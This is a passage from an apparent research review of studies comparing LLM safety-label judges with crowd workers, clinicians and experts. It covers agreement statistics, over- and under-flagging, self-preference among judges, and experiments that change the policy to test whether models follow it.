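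*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) found a different ordering in posts on X about the 2024 US presidential election. Six models and three crowd workers labelled each of 1,000 posts, using the same definitions of conspiracy, sensationalism, hate speech, speculation and satire. Individual models' agreement with the workers' majority vote ranged from a kappa of 0.56 to 0.62 on conspiracy, but from 0.28 to 0.46 on hate speech. Hate speech is hardly subtler than conspiracy, so explicitness can't fully explain the differences in agreement.

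Kappas for speculation were also low, at 0.26 to 0.37, but for a different reason. Three-model votes caught an average of 85% of the posts that the crowd had labelled as speculation, compared with only 64% for hate speech, so the low kappas for speculation must come mainly from over-flagging.

*HRGuard* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) studies conversations in which an AI assistant helps a user manipulate someone in a relationship, or helps a user who is being manipulated. In one conversation, the user wants a schedule of friendly follow-up messages to a lonely person who has stopped replying. The schedule's purpose is harmful, although the messages contain nothing hostile.

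Two annotators and GPT-4o-mini labelled 160 items. The model's kappa with the annotators was 0.82 to 0.85 on whether the assistant had appropriately refused, but only 0.33 on whether it had given protective help, such as advice on setting boundaries. The model found such help less often than the annotators did, in fewer than half of the items compared with about 80%, judging by the raw agreement and kappas. In nearly every disagreement, therefore, the model missed help that the annotators recognised.

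The model and the annotators rarely agreed that the assistant had helped with the manipulation. They used different scales, since the annotators answered yes or no while the model graded severity and only grades of 2 or more counted as harmful. But other models also disagreed widely with each other on this question. Qwen2.5-7B labelled 9% of unfiltered conversations as harmful assistance, while Llama-3.2-3B labelled 50% of largely the same set.

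| Study | Year | Model | Human reference | Items | Model–human kappa | Human–human kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Wynter and colleagues | 2025 (models from 2024) | Ten, including GPT-4 Turbo | Majority of three professional annotators | About 1,100 prompts per language | Weighted, shown only in a chart. Higher: insults, violence, sexual content. Lower: microaggressions, bias, identity attacks | 0.62 overall (weighted) |
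| Pattnayak and Chowdhuri | 2026 | GPT-4o | Bilingual annotators | 3,000 responses | Harmful instructions 0.71; health misinformation 0.70; harmless prompts 0.68; religious hate 0.67; hate speech 0.66; political manipulation 0.61; gender and caste discrimination 0.61; misinformation or conspiracy 0.59; ambiguous prompts 0.56 | 0.67 overall |
| Wang and colleagues | 2026 | Six, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Majority of three crowd workers | 1,000 posts | Conspiracy 0.56–0.62; hate speech 0.28–0.46; speculation 0.26–0.37 | Conspiracy 0.43; hate speech 0.32; speculation 0.21 |
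| Tan and colleagues | 2026 | GPT-4o-mini | Two annotators | 160 items | Refusal 0.82–0.85; protective help 0.33 | Refusal 0.97; protective help 0.45 |

The table omits sensationalism and satire because Wang and colleagues print identical figures for the two, apparently by mistake. Kappas in different rows cannot be compared because the samples and label sets differ. In IndicSafe, a category is the topic of the prompt, whereas in the other studies the raters decided whether the category applied. IndicSafe's annotators were bilingual employees, so the 0.70 on health misinformation does not measure how GPT-4o compares with clinicians.

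### Violence compared with financial advice

Tests of safety labels usually concentrate on overt harms such as violence. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) also covers advice in regulated fields such as finance, and automated decisions such as hiring. Six models judged GPT-4o-mini's responses to both kinds of request. The study has no human labels, so it can't show which model was right. But when models give the same response opposite labels, at most one can match the policy.

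Agreement on whether the English responses were safe had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.60 for violence and related crimes. For regulated advice and automated decisions, alpha was −0.04, no better than chance.

Much of the second result seems to come from one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which labelled most of these responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. The other models mostly accepted them. If one judge in six dissented on every item, 10 of the 15 pairs of judges would still agree, or 67%, and alpha would be negative. The observed agreement was 74%. Claude Haiku 4.5's disagreement with the other models looks more like a difference in policy than random error. One company might ban automated financial advice and another might allow it, and the question "Is the response safe?" does not specify which policy to apply.

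The judges also had an easier task on violence. GPT-4o-mini mostly refused those requests or answered with a standard disclaimer, and refusals are easy to recognise. It almost never refused the requests for advice or decisions, so the judges had to assess real answers, such as a predicted credit score with no warning. They sometimes missed what an answer left out. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled one response safe in English but its Hindi translation unsafe because it lacked a warning, although the English version lacked one too.

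### Why agreement may be low in a category

The most obvious explanation is a lack of explicit cues. A list of toxic words matched only about 24% of de Wynter and colleagues' toxic prompts, and an even smaller share of the culture-specific ones. For the rest, a rater has to work out the harm from the meaning. Recognising a refusal is much easier because most refusals use similar phrases.

Raters may also lack context. The election study's definition of speculation includes unverified claims that people spread for political advantage and that circulate in "ideological echo chambers". Raters can't see the motive or the circulation in a single post. In the relationship study, the right response to similar wording can be to refuse or to help, depending on whether the user is the manipulator or the target.

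Some definitions are vague or overlap. In RTP-LX, stereotyping counts as an identity attack, positive stereotyping counts as a microaggression, and bias covers content for or against any group, so one remark could fit all three. The election study's definition of hate speech includes libel. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) left specialised advice out of the harmful questions in *RAG-Safety-Bench* because they consider the category "often poorly defined and highly-contextual". Longer definitions might settle some of these cases.

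Disagreement among people limits how well any model can match them. In the election study, agreement among people and agreement between models and people followed the same order for the three categories in the table: conspiracy, then hate speech, then speculation. Workers further to the political right were also more likely to label a post as hate speech. But in RTP-LX, the annotators agreed about equally well in every category, while the models' agreement with them varied widely. Human disagreement can't explain that variation, so RTP-LX is the strongest evidence here that models miss subtle social harm, even though the models it tested are old.

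Kappa is lower for rarer categories even when a model's error rates stay the same. The models in the election study labelled 17% to 27% of posts as conspiracy but only 4% to 9% as hate speech. Three-model votes caught 81% of the posts that the crowd labelled as conspiracy, with an average kappa of 0.62. If the crowd labelled 20% of all posts as conspiracy, this implies that the votes wrongly flagged about 12% of the others. With the same error rates, kappa would be about 0.38 for a category that covers 6% of posts. The votes had a kappa of 0.43 on hate speech, so rarity alone could explain why agreement was lower there than on conspiracy.

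The models caught a smaller share of hate speech (64%) than of conspiracy (81%), and rarity does not explain the difference, although the hate speech figure is probably based on only about 60 posts. Rarity also does not explain the low kappa for speculation, which was the most common label.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

None of these studies varies the possible causes one at a time. An experiment could do so by applying a single policy to two versions of each harmful remark, one explicit and one implied. For example, "People from that caste are stupid" could be paired with "You're surprisingly articulate for someone from that caste".

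Raters would see each version with and without the surrounding conversation, and with either a brief or a detailed definition. Each of the eight resulting conditions would contain 100 harmful items and 100 harmless ones in a similar style, so that rarity could not affect the comparison. Several people trained on the policy would label the items under the same conditions as the model.

If the model missed more of the implied remarks in every condition, the likely cause would be the lack of explicit cues. If the gap closed when the conversation was visible, the cause would be missing context, and if it closed with the detailed definition, the cause would be the vagueness of the brief definition. Researchers could then repeat the comparison using only items on which all the trained annotators agreed, which would rule out human disagreement as the cause of any remaining gap. With 100 harmful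 items per condition, each under-flagging rate would have a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points either way, so the experiment would detect large gaps but not small ones.

### Ranking classifiers with unreliable labels

A model that often disagrees with people about individual posts can still rank classifiers much as people would. In *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?* (Piot, Otero and colleagues, 2025), three small open models labeled posts from three datasets as hate speech or not, without being given a definition. Mistral Nemo agreed most with the human majority, with kappas of 0.30 to 0.34. The other two models had kappas close to zero.

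The team then simulated classifiers of varying quality by randomly flipping different shares of the human labels. They ranked these classifiers by F1, first against the human labels and then against each model's labels. Nemo's labels produced almost the same order as the human ones, with rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. But on one dataset, the labels from a small DeepSeek model nearly reversed the order, with a correlation of −0.75.

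Simple arithmetic shows why poor labels can produce a good ranking. Suppose a model's labels match the human labels on a share *a* of posts, and a simulated classifier has a share *p* of the human labels flipped at random. The classifier and the model agree when both match the human label or when both differ from it, so their expected agreement is

a(1 − p) + (1 − a)p = a − (2a − 1)p

If the model labels 60% of posts correctly (*a* = 0.6), a classifier with 10% errors scores 0.58 against the model's labels and one with 20% errors scores 0.56, so the better classifier still ranks first. With enough posts, this holds whenever *a* is above one half. F1 also depends on how common hate speech is, but random errors lower it in a similar way.

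Real classifiers do not make random errors. Suppose one classifier flags every post that contains a slur, while another follows a policy that lets people quote abuse they have received. If the labelling model also flags those quotes, its labels could rank the first classifier higher, even though the second follows the policy better. The simulation could not reveal this problem. *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (Atil, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) found only low to moderate agreement between large models and people on the harmfulness of real outputs from three small models.

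Training on the labels is riskier than ranking with them because a guard model learns from the individual labels, including any consistent mistakes. Nemo's rank correlation was highest on the HateXplain dataset, yet it flagged about half of the posts there that the human majority had not called hateful (7,175 posts). HateXplain's annotators had a separate label for offensive posts, and Piot and colleagues counted those posts as not hateful. Nemo had no instruction to make that distinction, so a guard model trained on its labels could learn to treat ordinary rudeness as hate speech.

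It could also protect some groups less than others, but the study does not settle whether this is likely. Piot and colleagues report that a majority vote of the three models missed 9% of hate aimed at men and 36% of hate aimed at Jewish people. But the group totals behind these percentages add up to about 29,800, while HateXplain has only about 5,900 hateful posts. A post can have several targets, but an average of five is implausible, so the totals probably include posts that were not hateful. If so, the percentages understate how much hate speech the models missed and may rank the groups in the wrong order.

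## Comparisons with clinicians on medical and mental health harm

Crowd workers can usually recognise an insult or a threat, but they may not know enough medicine to see why a reply to a patient is dangerous. Several teams have asked clinicians and models to judge the same material. The models agreed closely with clinicians on suicide risk, but they labelled too few responses as harmful in a study of missing information. In an audit of hospital decisions, a model flagged about twice as many as the clinicians did. These differences seem to depend largely on what each study counted as harm and how precisely its rubric stated the threshold.

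### A rubric that states the threshold

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, evaluated VERA-MH, an automated safety test for chatbots that talk to people at risk of suicide. Models played users with different levels of risk in 90 conversations with general-purpose chatbots. Six clinicians, each with at least eight years of experience, rated the conversations, with three clinicians rating each one. All six worked for Spring Health, the company behind the test.

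The rubric has five dimensions: whether the chatbot notices possible risk, asks about it, guides the user to human care, responds supportively and respects the limits of AI. The chatbot's behaviour on each is rated as best practice, suboptimal with low potential for harm, high potential for harm, or not relevant. The clinicians filled in a form with 30 items, and the most serious problem they recorded on a dimension determined its rating. For example, if a user shows signs of risk and the chatbot never clarifies whether they are safe or having suicidal thoughts, the rating for asking about risk is "high potential for harm". The model judges received the same items and instructions.

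Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.76 with GPT-4o added as another rater. Four different judges reached 0.77 to 0.82 against the clinicians' majority rating. Even with this rubric, when two clinicians gave different ratings, the most common combination was "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

GPT-4o under-flagged high harm at a rate of about 19% and over-flagged it at about 6%. In 1,350 comparisons with individual clinicians, it gave a safer rating 61 times when the clinician chose "high potential for harm", and it chose "high potential for harm" 53 times when the clinician gave a safer rating. These counts are similar, but the rates differ because the clinicians chose "high potential for harm" much less often than the two safer ratings. Compared with the clinicians' majority rating, the four judges missed between 15% and 23% of the high-harm cases.

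The direction of disagreement also varied by dimension. On guiding users to human care, GPT-4o was stricter than the clinicians in 13.3% of comparisons and more lenient in 5.3%. On asking about risk, it was stricter in 6.6% and more lenient in 10.5%. Each percentage represents only about four to ten conversations, so the pattern could be due to chance.

### Answers given with too little information

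A confident medical answer can be harmful without containing a false statement, because facts missing from the question might have changed the advice. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested this by cutting off the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations and having four models respond to each one. A response counted as appropriate if it acknowledged the gap, expressed suitable uncertainty or asked a clarifying question, and as unsafe if it gave a definitive answer as though nothing were missing.

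Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, who is also a physician, labelled 50 of the 200 responses without knowing which model had written them. The independent clinicians labelled 48% and 30% of the responses unsafe, with a kappa of 0.47 between them. When the same four models served as judges, GPT-5.5 labelled 16% unsafe, Claude Opus 4.8 20%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 28% and Grok 4.3 34%.

All four judges were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician, and three were more lenient than the majority of the three human raters. Only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the less strict clinician. It missed 17 of the 24 responses that the stricter clinician called unsafe and 9 of the 15 that the less strict one called unsafe. The stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of even the 31 responses that all four judges accepted.

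The criterion's wording may explain much of this leniency. It accepts any one of three behaviours and doesn't specify how much uncertainty is enough. A response that firmly recommends a treatment and ends with a polite question could meet it, although a clinician might think the recommendation should have waited for the answer. The criterion also doesn't specify whether a response should clarify before advising or give conditional safety advice while acknowledging the uncertainty. Afrasyab suggests that the two clinicians may have followed different policies on this, both of them defensible.

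The cuts also produced some poor test items. Afrasyab checked the 33 distinct prompts behind the 50 responses and found that 24 broke off mid-word, 14 were still answerable and 7 were rewriting or administrative tasks. But excluding the unsuitable items widened the gap between the judges and the human majority from 21 to 29 percentage points, so these items don't account for the leniency. The second figure is based on only 28 responses and relies on Afrasyab's own classification.

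### Judges stricter than the clinicians

*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite error by replaying 192 hospital admissions and 108 teaching cases in stages.

 

At each stage, an AI system received only the information available by then and chose tests, treatments and next steps. A separate model, Qwen3.8-27B, rated the potential harm of each decision from 0 to 3, and decisions rated 2 (moderate) or higher counted as "potentially unsafe". Three annotators from a pool of ten with clinical backgrounds also rated a sample of 1,372 decisions. The median of their ratings became the reference label, except where they disagreed most widely, and senior physicians settled those cases.

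When the sample was weighted to represent all decisions, the judge called 50.0% potentially unsafe, the clinicians called 23.5% potentially unsafe, and kappa was 0.21. These figures imply that the judge flagged about 43% of the decisions the clinicians did not consider unsafe and missed about 28% of those they did.

Many of the failures were omissions. In one hospital's cases, the physicians' most common criticism was that the system had left out a time-critical action (42%). Judging an omission requires deciding which actions were already due and how much a delay matters. The rubric lists "limited delays" under mild harm and "delayed diagnosis or treatment" under moderate harm, so a late test could fall on either side of the threshold. Clinicians found this difficult too. In a pilot where all ten annotators rated the same 50 errors, their kappa on moderate or severe harm was only 0.16.

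How the study combined ratings may have widened the gap. The judge split each decision into elements, such as a test or a treatment, and the most harmful element set the score. If harmless decisions have eight elements each, and the judge independently misrates each element as moderately harmful 5% of the time, it will wrongly flag 34% of those decisions. Taking the median of the three annotators' ratings has the opposite effect, because at least two of them must consider a decision unsafe for it to be labeled unsafe.

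Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *PatientAgentBench*, also found that LLM judges were stricter than clinicians. Their benchmark, developed at Amazon, tests agents that book appointments and manage prescriptions for simulated patients. Eight clinicians scored 75 conversations from 1 to 5, and three of the clinicians covered safety and triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care). A jury of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored safety 0.95 points lower than the clinicians on average and triage 0.52 points lower.

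The jury and the clinicians were within one point of each other on safety in 79% of conversations. This measure of agreement is lenient, since two raters who picked scores at random would be within one point 52% of the time, and a jury that always scored exactly one point too low would be within one point every time. It can also count a pass and a fail as agreement, because 3 is a pass and 2 is a fail. The team had chosen these two jurors partly because they agreed well with clinicians.

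The rubric requires a safety score of 1 for certain failures, such as not providing crisis resources in a mental health emergency. The jury may have applied such rules literally, while the clinicians gave some credit for the rest of the conversation. Vatanparvar and colleagues consider the strictness desirable because the jury is more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a problem. The strictness is less clearly an advantage when the labels are used to train a guard model, which would also learn from the false alarms.

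In *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026), simulated clients try to elicit harmful behaviour from a model acting as a counsellor. GPT-4o-mini graded the severity of the counsellor's replies from 1 to 5, and two experts independently judged whether each of 100 dialogues was harmful. Raw agreement was 87% with one expert, 80% with the other, and 78% when a dialogue counted as harmful only if both experts said so. Kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39, because most of the dialogues were harmful.

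The error counts here are calculated from the published precision and recall. GPT-4o-mini flagged 5 of the 9 dialogues that the first expert called safe and 14 of the 23 that the second did. It missed only 7 of the 82 that the first expert called harmful and 4 of the 67 that the second did. A low threshold probably contributed to the false alarms, since the study counted grade 2 as harmful even though the judge's instructions label that grade "Minimal Concern".

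### A harmless-looking reply about antidepressants

In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a counsellor's reply is unsafe because of what it leaves out. A client says that herbal supplements work as well as antidepressants, and would rather take the supplements than the medication their doctor prescribed. The counsellor answers that the client seems interested in natural approaches and that some people prefer them. This reply has a severity of 4 out of 5 on the rubric.

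The reply doesn't correct the client's belief, ask whether they have stopped taking the medication, or suggest speaking to their doctor first. The client could reasonably conclude that the counsellor approves of stopping, even though the reply contains no insult, false claim or dangerous instruction.

The label depends on how the policy defines harm. A policy that forbids dangerous statements would allow the reply. So would one that forbids unjustified certainty, because the counsellor asserts almost nothing. The reply would violate a policy that requires a counsellor to ask about changes to prescribed medication.

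Another example is almost identical, except that the client doesn't mention a prescription and the counsellor ends by asking what draws them to supplements. Its severity is only 2. A labelling model given the reply without the client's message could not take the prescription into account.

Human annotators also find this kind of harm difficult to judge. Replies in which a counsellor passively accepts a false belief were among the three types they agreed on least. A written policy could make the judgment easier by stating the required action, as VERA-MH does for suicide risk.

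### Whether models under-flag specialist harm

The table gives error rates for the studies that report enough information to calculate them. Most of the rates are derived from published totals.

| Study and judge | Agreement among clinicians | Judge's agreement with clinicians | Over-flagging | Under-flagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bentley and colleagues, GPT-4o | Alpha 0.77 | Alpha 0.81 with the majority | 6% | 19% |
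| Afrasyab, four judges against the stricter clinician | Kappa 0.47 | Kappa 0.26–0.55 | 4–8% | 38–71% |
| Afrasyab, four judges against the other clinician | Kappa 0.47 | Kappa 0.27–0.45 | 6–20% | 33–60% |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B | Kappa 0.16 in the pilot | Kappa 0.21 | 43% | 28% |
| Lee and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini against each expert | 72–81% raw agreement | Kappa 0.33 and 0.39 | 56% and 61% | 9% and 6% |

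These studies found different patterns of error, so they don't support the claim that models generally under-flag specialist harm. Models under-flagged harm in the missing-information study, but over-flagging was a much larger problem in the counselling dialogues. In the hospital audit, the judge often made both errors.

A difference in threshold cannot fully explain the hospital results. If the judge had flagged every decision that the clinicians considered unsafe, then added milder cases until it had flagged 50%, kappa would have been about 0.47. The actual kappa was 0.21, so the judge and the clinicians also disagreed about which decisions were more dangerous. Raising the judge's threshold would reduce its false alarms but increase its misses.

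GPT-5.5's errors in the missing-information study look more like a difference in threshold. It flagged only eight responses, and the stricter clinician agreed with seven of those flags, so a more exact criterion might help more there. But none of these studies gave one judge several rubrics for the same items, so the effect of the rubric can only be inferred from studies that also differ in their models and material.

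*Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (Sankar, Nafar and colleagues, 2026) reports much better agreement on a subtle kind of harm. In this study at the online therapy company BetterHelp, Claude Opus 4.5 tagged stigmatising statements in models' reasoning about people with mental health conditions. Two clinical experts reviewed 100 examples and found 98 correct tags, 5 wrong ones and 9 omissions. But the experts saw the model's tags, severity scores and explanations before giving their own judgments, much like GuardSet's reviewers. They also had to find any untagged stigmatising statements themselves, so there may have been more than nine omissions.

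Clinicians can correct a judge's overall harm rate without labelling every decision, as Chen and colleagues did with a weighted sample. The clinicians confirmed about 34% of the judge's flags and considered about 13% of the unflagged decisions unsafe. The judge flagged half of all decisions, so the corrected rate is the average of the two, about 23.5%. This is a better estimate of how often harm occurs, but it doesn't show which of the remaining labels are wrong.

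### Judging a model from the same provider

A model that labels its own responses, or those of a related model, may be too lenient. Afrasyab's four judges each rated 50 responses from every model, including their own. GPT-5.5 labeled 14% of its own responses unsafe, compared with an average of 30% for the other three judges. Based on GPT-5.5's labels alone, it ranked second safest of the four models. When Afrasyab excluded each model's ratings of its own responses, GPT-5.5 fell to third, close to last place.

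Part of this 16-point gap comes from GPT-5.5's general leniency. It also accepted other models' responses about 5 points more often than their other judges did, and subtracting this leaves a gap of about 11 points. The same calculation gives 11 points for Gemini, 4 for Grok and −2 for Claude.

To test the overall pattern, Afrasyab compared the real pairing of judges and models with the other 23 possible pairings. None produced as large an effect, which gives a p-value of 0.04, the lowest possible with four pairs. The effect for GPT-5.5 alone was not statistically significant. Because the study included only one model from each provider, it can't separate a preference for the provider from a preference for a familiar style.

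GPT-4o agreed most closely with Bentley and colleagues' clinicians when it rated its own conversations, but the clinicians also agreed with each other most on those conversations. Bentley and colleagues recommend against using a single model to evaluate itself and suggest pooling several judges.

Lee and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite recheck GPT-4o-mini's labels. They reported no sign of self-preference because the two judges agreed no more often about OpenAI's model than about Google's. This test is unconvincing because if GPT-4o-mini favoured OpenAI's model and Gemini did not, the judges should agree less often about it. Comparing how often each judge flagged each model would be more informative. The recheck does show how much the choice of judge matters, since the two agreed on only 41% to 62% of replies, depending on the counsellor model.

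The two models that served as jurors in PatientAgentBench also received its two highest overall scores, 4.25 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 4.22 for GPT-5.5. Claude Sonnet 5 followed with 4.20, so even a slight self-preference could have changed the top ranking. Self-preference is less likely to explain the jurors' larger lead over Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 3.78. Comparing the jury's scores with the clinicians' separately for each agent would test for self-preference.

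### Law, finance, chemistry and biology

Comparable expert panels are hard to find outside medicine. The study of legal reasoning described earlier compared model and human scores for argument quality, not for harm to a client. The comparison of model judges on financial advice had no human labels. In chemistry and biology, there seems to be no published comparison in which several specialists and a model independently labelled the same responses for harm. Such a study would be harder to publish in full because some of the responses could contain hazardous information.

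The medical results do not predict which way a model would err in these fields, since the direction of error changed even between medical studies. A useful panel would need to include answers that are unsafe only because they omit something. For example, a reply might explain accurately how to contest an eviction but leave out the deadline for responding to the court. Lawyers and a model could each label it with and without a policy that requires any answer about a court case to mention deadlines.

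## Experiments that change the policy and watch the label

A model can match human labels without following the policy, because its implicit concept of harm agrees with most policies about most content. Nearly every policy, for example, forbids instructions for making a bomb. The model's concept and the policy lead to different labels mainly on subjects where policies differ, such as alcohol, sexual content or slurs that a group has reclaimed. To find out which one a model applies, researchers keep the content fixed and change the rule. None of the medical studies did this. If the new rule requires a different label, only a model that applies the policy will change its label.

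### Deleting the rule that an item breaks

Suppose a tourist assistant like the one in IBM's example has three rules. It must not give information about alcoholic drinks, explain how to avoid customs duty, or reveal other guests' details. A user asks where to find a brewery and the assistant gives an address. This breaks only the alcohol rule, so the correct label is "unsafe". If the company deletes that rule, the correct label becomes "safe", although the conversation is the same.

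The table adds two imaginary models that ignore the policy. One flags every mention of alcohol and the other never does.

| Rules in the policy | Correct label | Model that always flags alcohol | Model that never flags alcohol |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |
| Alcohol rule deleted | Safe | Unsafe | Safe |
| Customs rule deleted | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |

Each imaginary model gets at least one row right. The model that never flags alcohol gives the correct label after the deletion, so a fair test has to check the labels before and after the change.

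In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) ran a deletion test on Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, with and without its reasoning mode, and on DynaGuard-8B, a guard model designed to accept custom policies. For each item that broke the policy, they deleted only the rules it broke. Qwen3-4B switched to "safe" in 64% of cases without reasoning and 82% with it, while DynaGuard-8B switched in only 36%.

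DynaGuard-8B depends on having some policy. When the team deleted every rule, all three models labelled almost everything safe. But when the team deleted only the rule an item had violated, DynaGuard-8B usually still flagged the item. It may have matched the item to a related rule, or its training may have taught it to flag such content whenever it is given a policy. Some of these flags could even be correct, if another rule overlapped with the deleted one.

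The 64% for Qwen3-4B may overstate how often the model switched its label, because the published rates may include items that were already labelled safe with the full policy. Qwen3-4B's F1 with that policy was only 26.9 out of 100, so it had probably missed many of the violations. Suppose a model flags 40 of 100 violating items with the full policy and 36 after the deletion. It now labels 64 items safe, but it has changed only four labels. Excluding items that were already labelled safe would also make DynaGuard-8B's result worse.

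Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on policies reduced DynaGuard-8B's ability to reason about them. Their comparison with Qwen3-4B does not establish this, because DynaGuard-8B is about twice the size and so cannot be the same model with extra training. Comparing DynaGuard-8B with the model it was built from would show whether they are right.

### Swapping one definition of toxicity for another

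In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) replaced whole definitions. They tested nine models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT families, all from early 2025 or earlier, on 1,000 comments from each of five datasets. The datasets define their target differently, and the last two columns of the table apply each definition to an invented comment.

| Dataset | Source | What counts | "You're a useless idiot" | "Damn, I missed again" |
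|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter Hate | Social media | Hatred or insults aimed at a group because of race, religion, gender or a similar trait | No | No |
| Fox News | News comments | Threatening or demeaning people because of their identity | No | No |
| GameTox | Game chat | Hate, threats, extremism, insults, or anything else that spoils the game | Yes | No |
| OLID | Social media | Insults, threats or any profanity | Yes | Yes |
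| Jigsaw | Forum comments | Rude or disrespectful remarks likely to drive someone out of a discussion | Yes | No |

The models labelled the comments with no definition, with the dataset's own definition, and with definitions from other datasets. The team also used a sixth definition, from a study of game chat, that covers sarcasm and veiled insults. To see how a definition affected flagging, they calculated

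prediction bias = share of comments the model flags − share the dataset labels as positive

The two narrow definitions, which require an attack on someone's identity, produced biases of −7 and −12 percentage points, and the two broadest produced biases of +9 and +13. The models therefore flagged more or less content depending on the definition.

The models' reported confidence hardly changed. On a scale from 0 to 100, it averaged 87.0 with no definition, 88.1 with the correct one and between 85.0 and 90.6 with the wrong ones. Casanova and colleagues call this a calibration failure, although they accept that a model can't be expected to know which policy the user intended. A model that carefully applies the definition it receives ought to be confident. Developers therefore can't use confidence scores to detect that someone has pasted the wrong policy into the prompt.

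The experiment does not show whether the models applied the swapped definitions correctly, because the team scored every label against the dataset's original labels. If a model is given the Twitter definition for forum comments and does not flag "You're a useless idiot", it has followed its instructions, but the team counts this as an error. People would have to relabel the comments under each swapped definition to show which of the models' labels are correct under that definition.

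Surprisingly, the Fox News definition averaged 82.6% accuracy when applied to other datasets, slightly above the 82.0% average for each dataset's own definition. The two averages are not directly comparable, because the first leaves out the Fox News comments, which were among the harder ones to label, and the second includes them. Even so, Casanova and colleagues point out that a dataset's labels may fit another definition better than its own, for instance if its annotators relied on their own opinions.

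### Errors that a definition does not correct

To measure how far instructions can change a model's mind, Casanova and colleagues compared its labels with and without them:

rescue rate = P(correct with the new prompt | wrong without it)

corruption rate = P(wrong with the new prompt | correct without it)

The overall rescue rate was 34.8%, so nearly two thirds of the initial errors persisted. However, this figure pools several kinds of prompt, and at least half of them contained a definition from a different dataset, so they should not be expected to correct errors.

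The rate for the correct definition alone can be estimated from other figures in the paper. Adding the dataset's own definition changed 11.3% of the labels and raised accuracy from 80.3% to 82.0%. With only two possible labels, every change either corrects an error (a rescue) or creates one (a corruption), so rescues make up about 6.5% of all labels and corruptions about 4.8%. Dividing by the initial errors (19.7%) and the initial correct labels (80.3%) gives a rescue rate of about 33% and a corruption rate of about 6%. The correct definition did no better at fixing errors than the pooled prompts, and it corrupted about three correct labels for every four errors it fixed.

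Larger models were not consistently easier to correct. Mistral-Small-24B had the highest pooled rescue rate, at 44%, compared with 31% for Llama-3.1-70B. However, the Twitter definition also turned 21% of Mistral-Small-24B's correct labels on other datasets into errors.

High-confidence errors were the most persistent. Prompts corrected 52% of errors made with a confidence between 60 and 70, but only 21% of those above 90. In a separate test, the team tried three times to correct each error, first adding examples, then the definition, then a request to reconsider, but corrected only 18.7% of errors. The models could see their earlier answers, which may have encouraged them to repeat those answers.

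A strong implicit concept of toxicity would explain these results, but wrong dataset labels would explain some of them too. If a model disagrees with 20% of a dataset's labels, and a quarter of the labels it disagrees with are wrong, then a quarter of its "errors" are correct answers that no prompt should change. Other comments lack context. A comment that just says "noob" could be an insult or a joke between friends, and the model can't tell which from a definition.

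### Predicting which model suits a definition

Casanova and colleagues also looked for a way to choose a labelling model before collecting any labels. Their measure, definition-specific familiarity (DSF), compares the model's own description of a concept with the dataset's definition. They first ask the model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic. A sentence encoder then converts the explanation and the definition into vectors, lists of numbers that point in similar directions when two texts have similar meanings. The cosine of the angle between the vectors measures this similarity, and the team averages it over six encoders:

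DSF = (1/6) Σₖ cos(vₖ(model's explanation), vₖ(dataset's definition))

where vₖ is the vector from encoder k.

They calculated DSF for nine models on six datasets, adding a second Jigsaw dataset to the original five. Across the 54 model-dataset pairs, DSF had a correlation of 0.74 with accuracy, but much of this arose because some datasets are easier than others. Controlling for the dataset reduced the correlation to 0.41 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.62). Memorisation of the comments is unlikely to explain the remaining correlation, because three measures of how well the models could reproduce the datasets' text had slightly negative partial correlations with accuracy.

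After adjusting for differences between datasets, a partial correlation of 0.41 accounts for about 17% of the remaining variation in accuracy. It could help a developer shortlist models, but it can't replace a labelled test sample. It also doesn't show that a closer match between concepts causes better labelling, because the adjustment doesn't remove differences between models. A more capable model might both write a fuller explanation and label more accurately for unrelated reasons.

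### Definitions that reverse a familiar judgment

The main dataset in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) contains 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. Professional annotators had recorded each prompt's subject and severity, so the team could work out its correct label whenever the definition changed.

Thirteen models received two revised definitions. The first made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. The second made every mention of a sensitive subject unsafe, including a question about where to find help for self-harm. The revisions should have changed more than 15% of the labels, but the models changed only about 5% on average.

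When the team removed the original definition, accuracy changed by at most two percentage points. That definition resembled the policies of the leading AI companies, so the models could score well without it. Most published agreement figures come from similarly ordinary policies, so they are weak evidence of how a model would handle an unusual one.

Two controls help to explain the failure. In the first, the policy defined only mentions of a ball sport as unsafe. Most of the models labelled every item correctly, so they could follow an odd definition when it had nothing to do with safety. But the Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model, mislabelled 15% to 45% of the prompts that were harmful in the usual sense and did not mention sport.

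In the second control, the team kept the revised definitions but called the two classes "1" and "2" and removed every reference to safety. The models then changed more than twice as many labels. They still changed too few, but the difference shows that they had understood the definitions and prompts well enough to do better. The words "safe" and "unsafe" seem to have triggered the implicit concept. Neutral class names would be an easy precaution when labelling data under an unusual policy.

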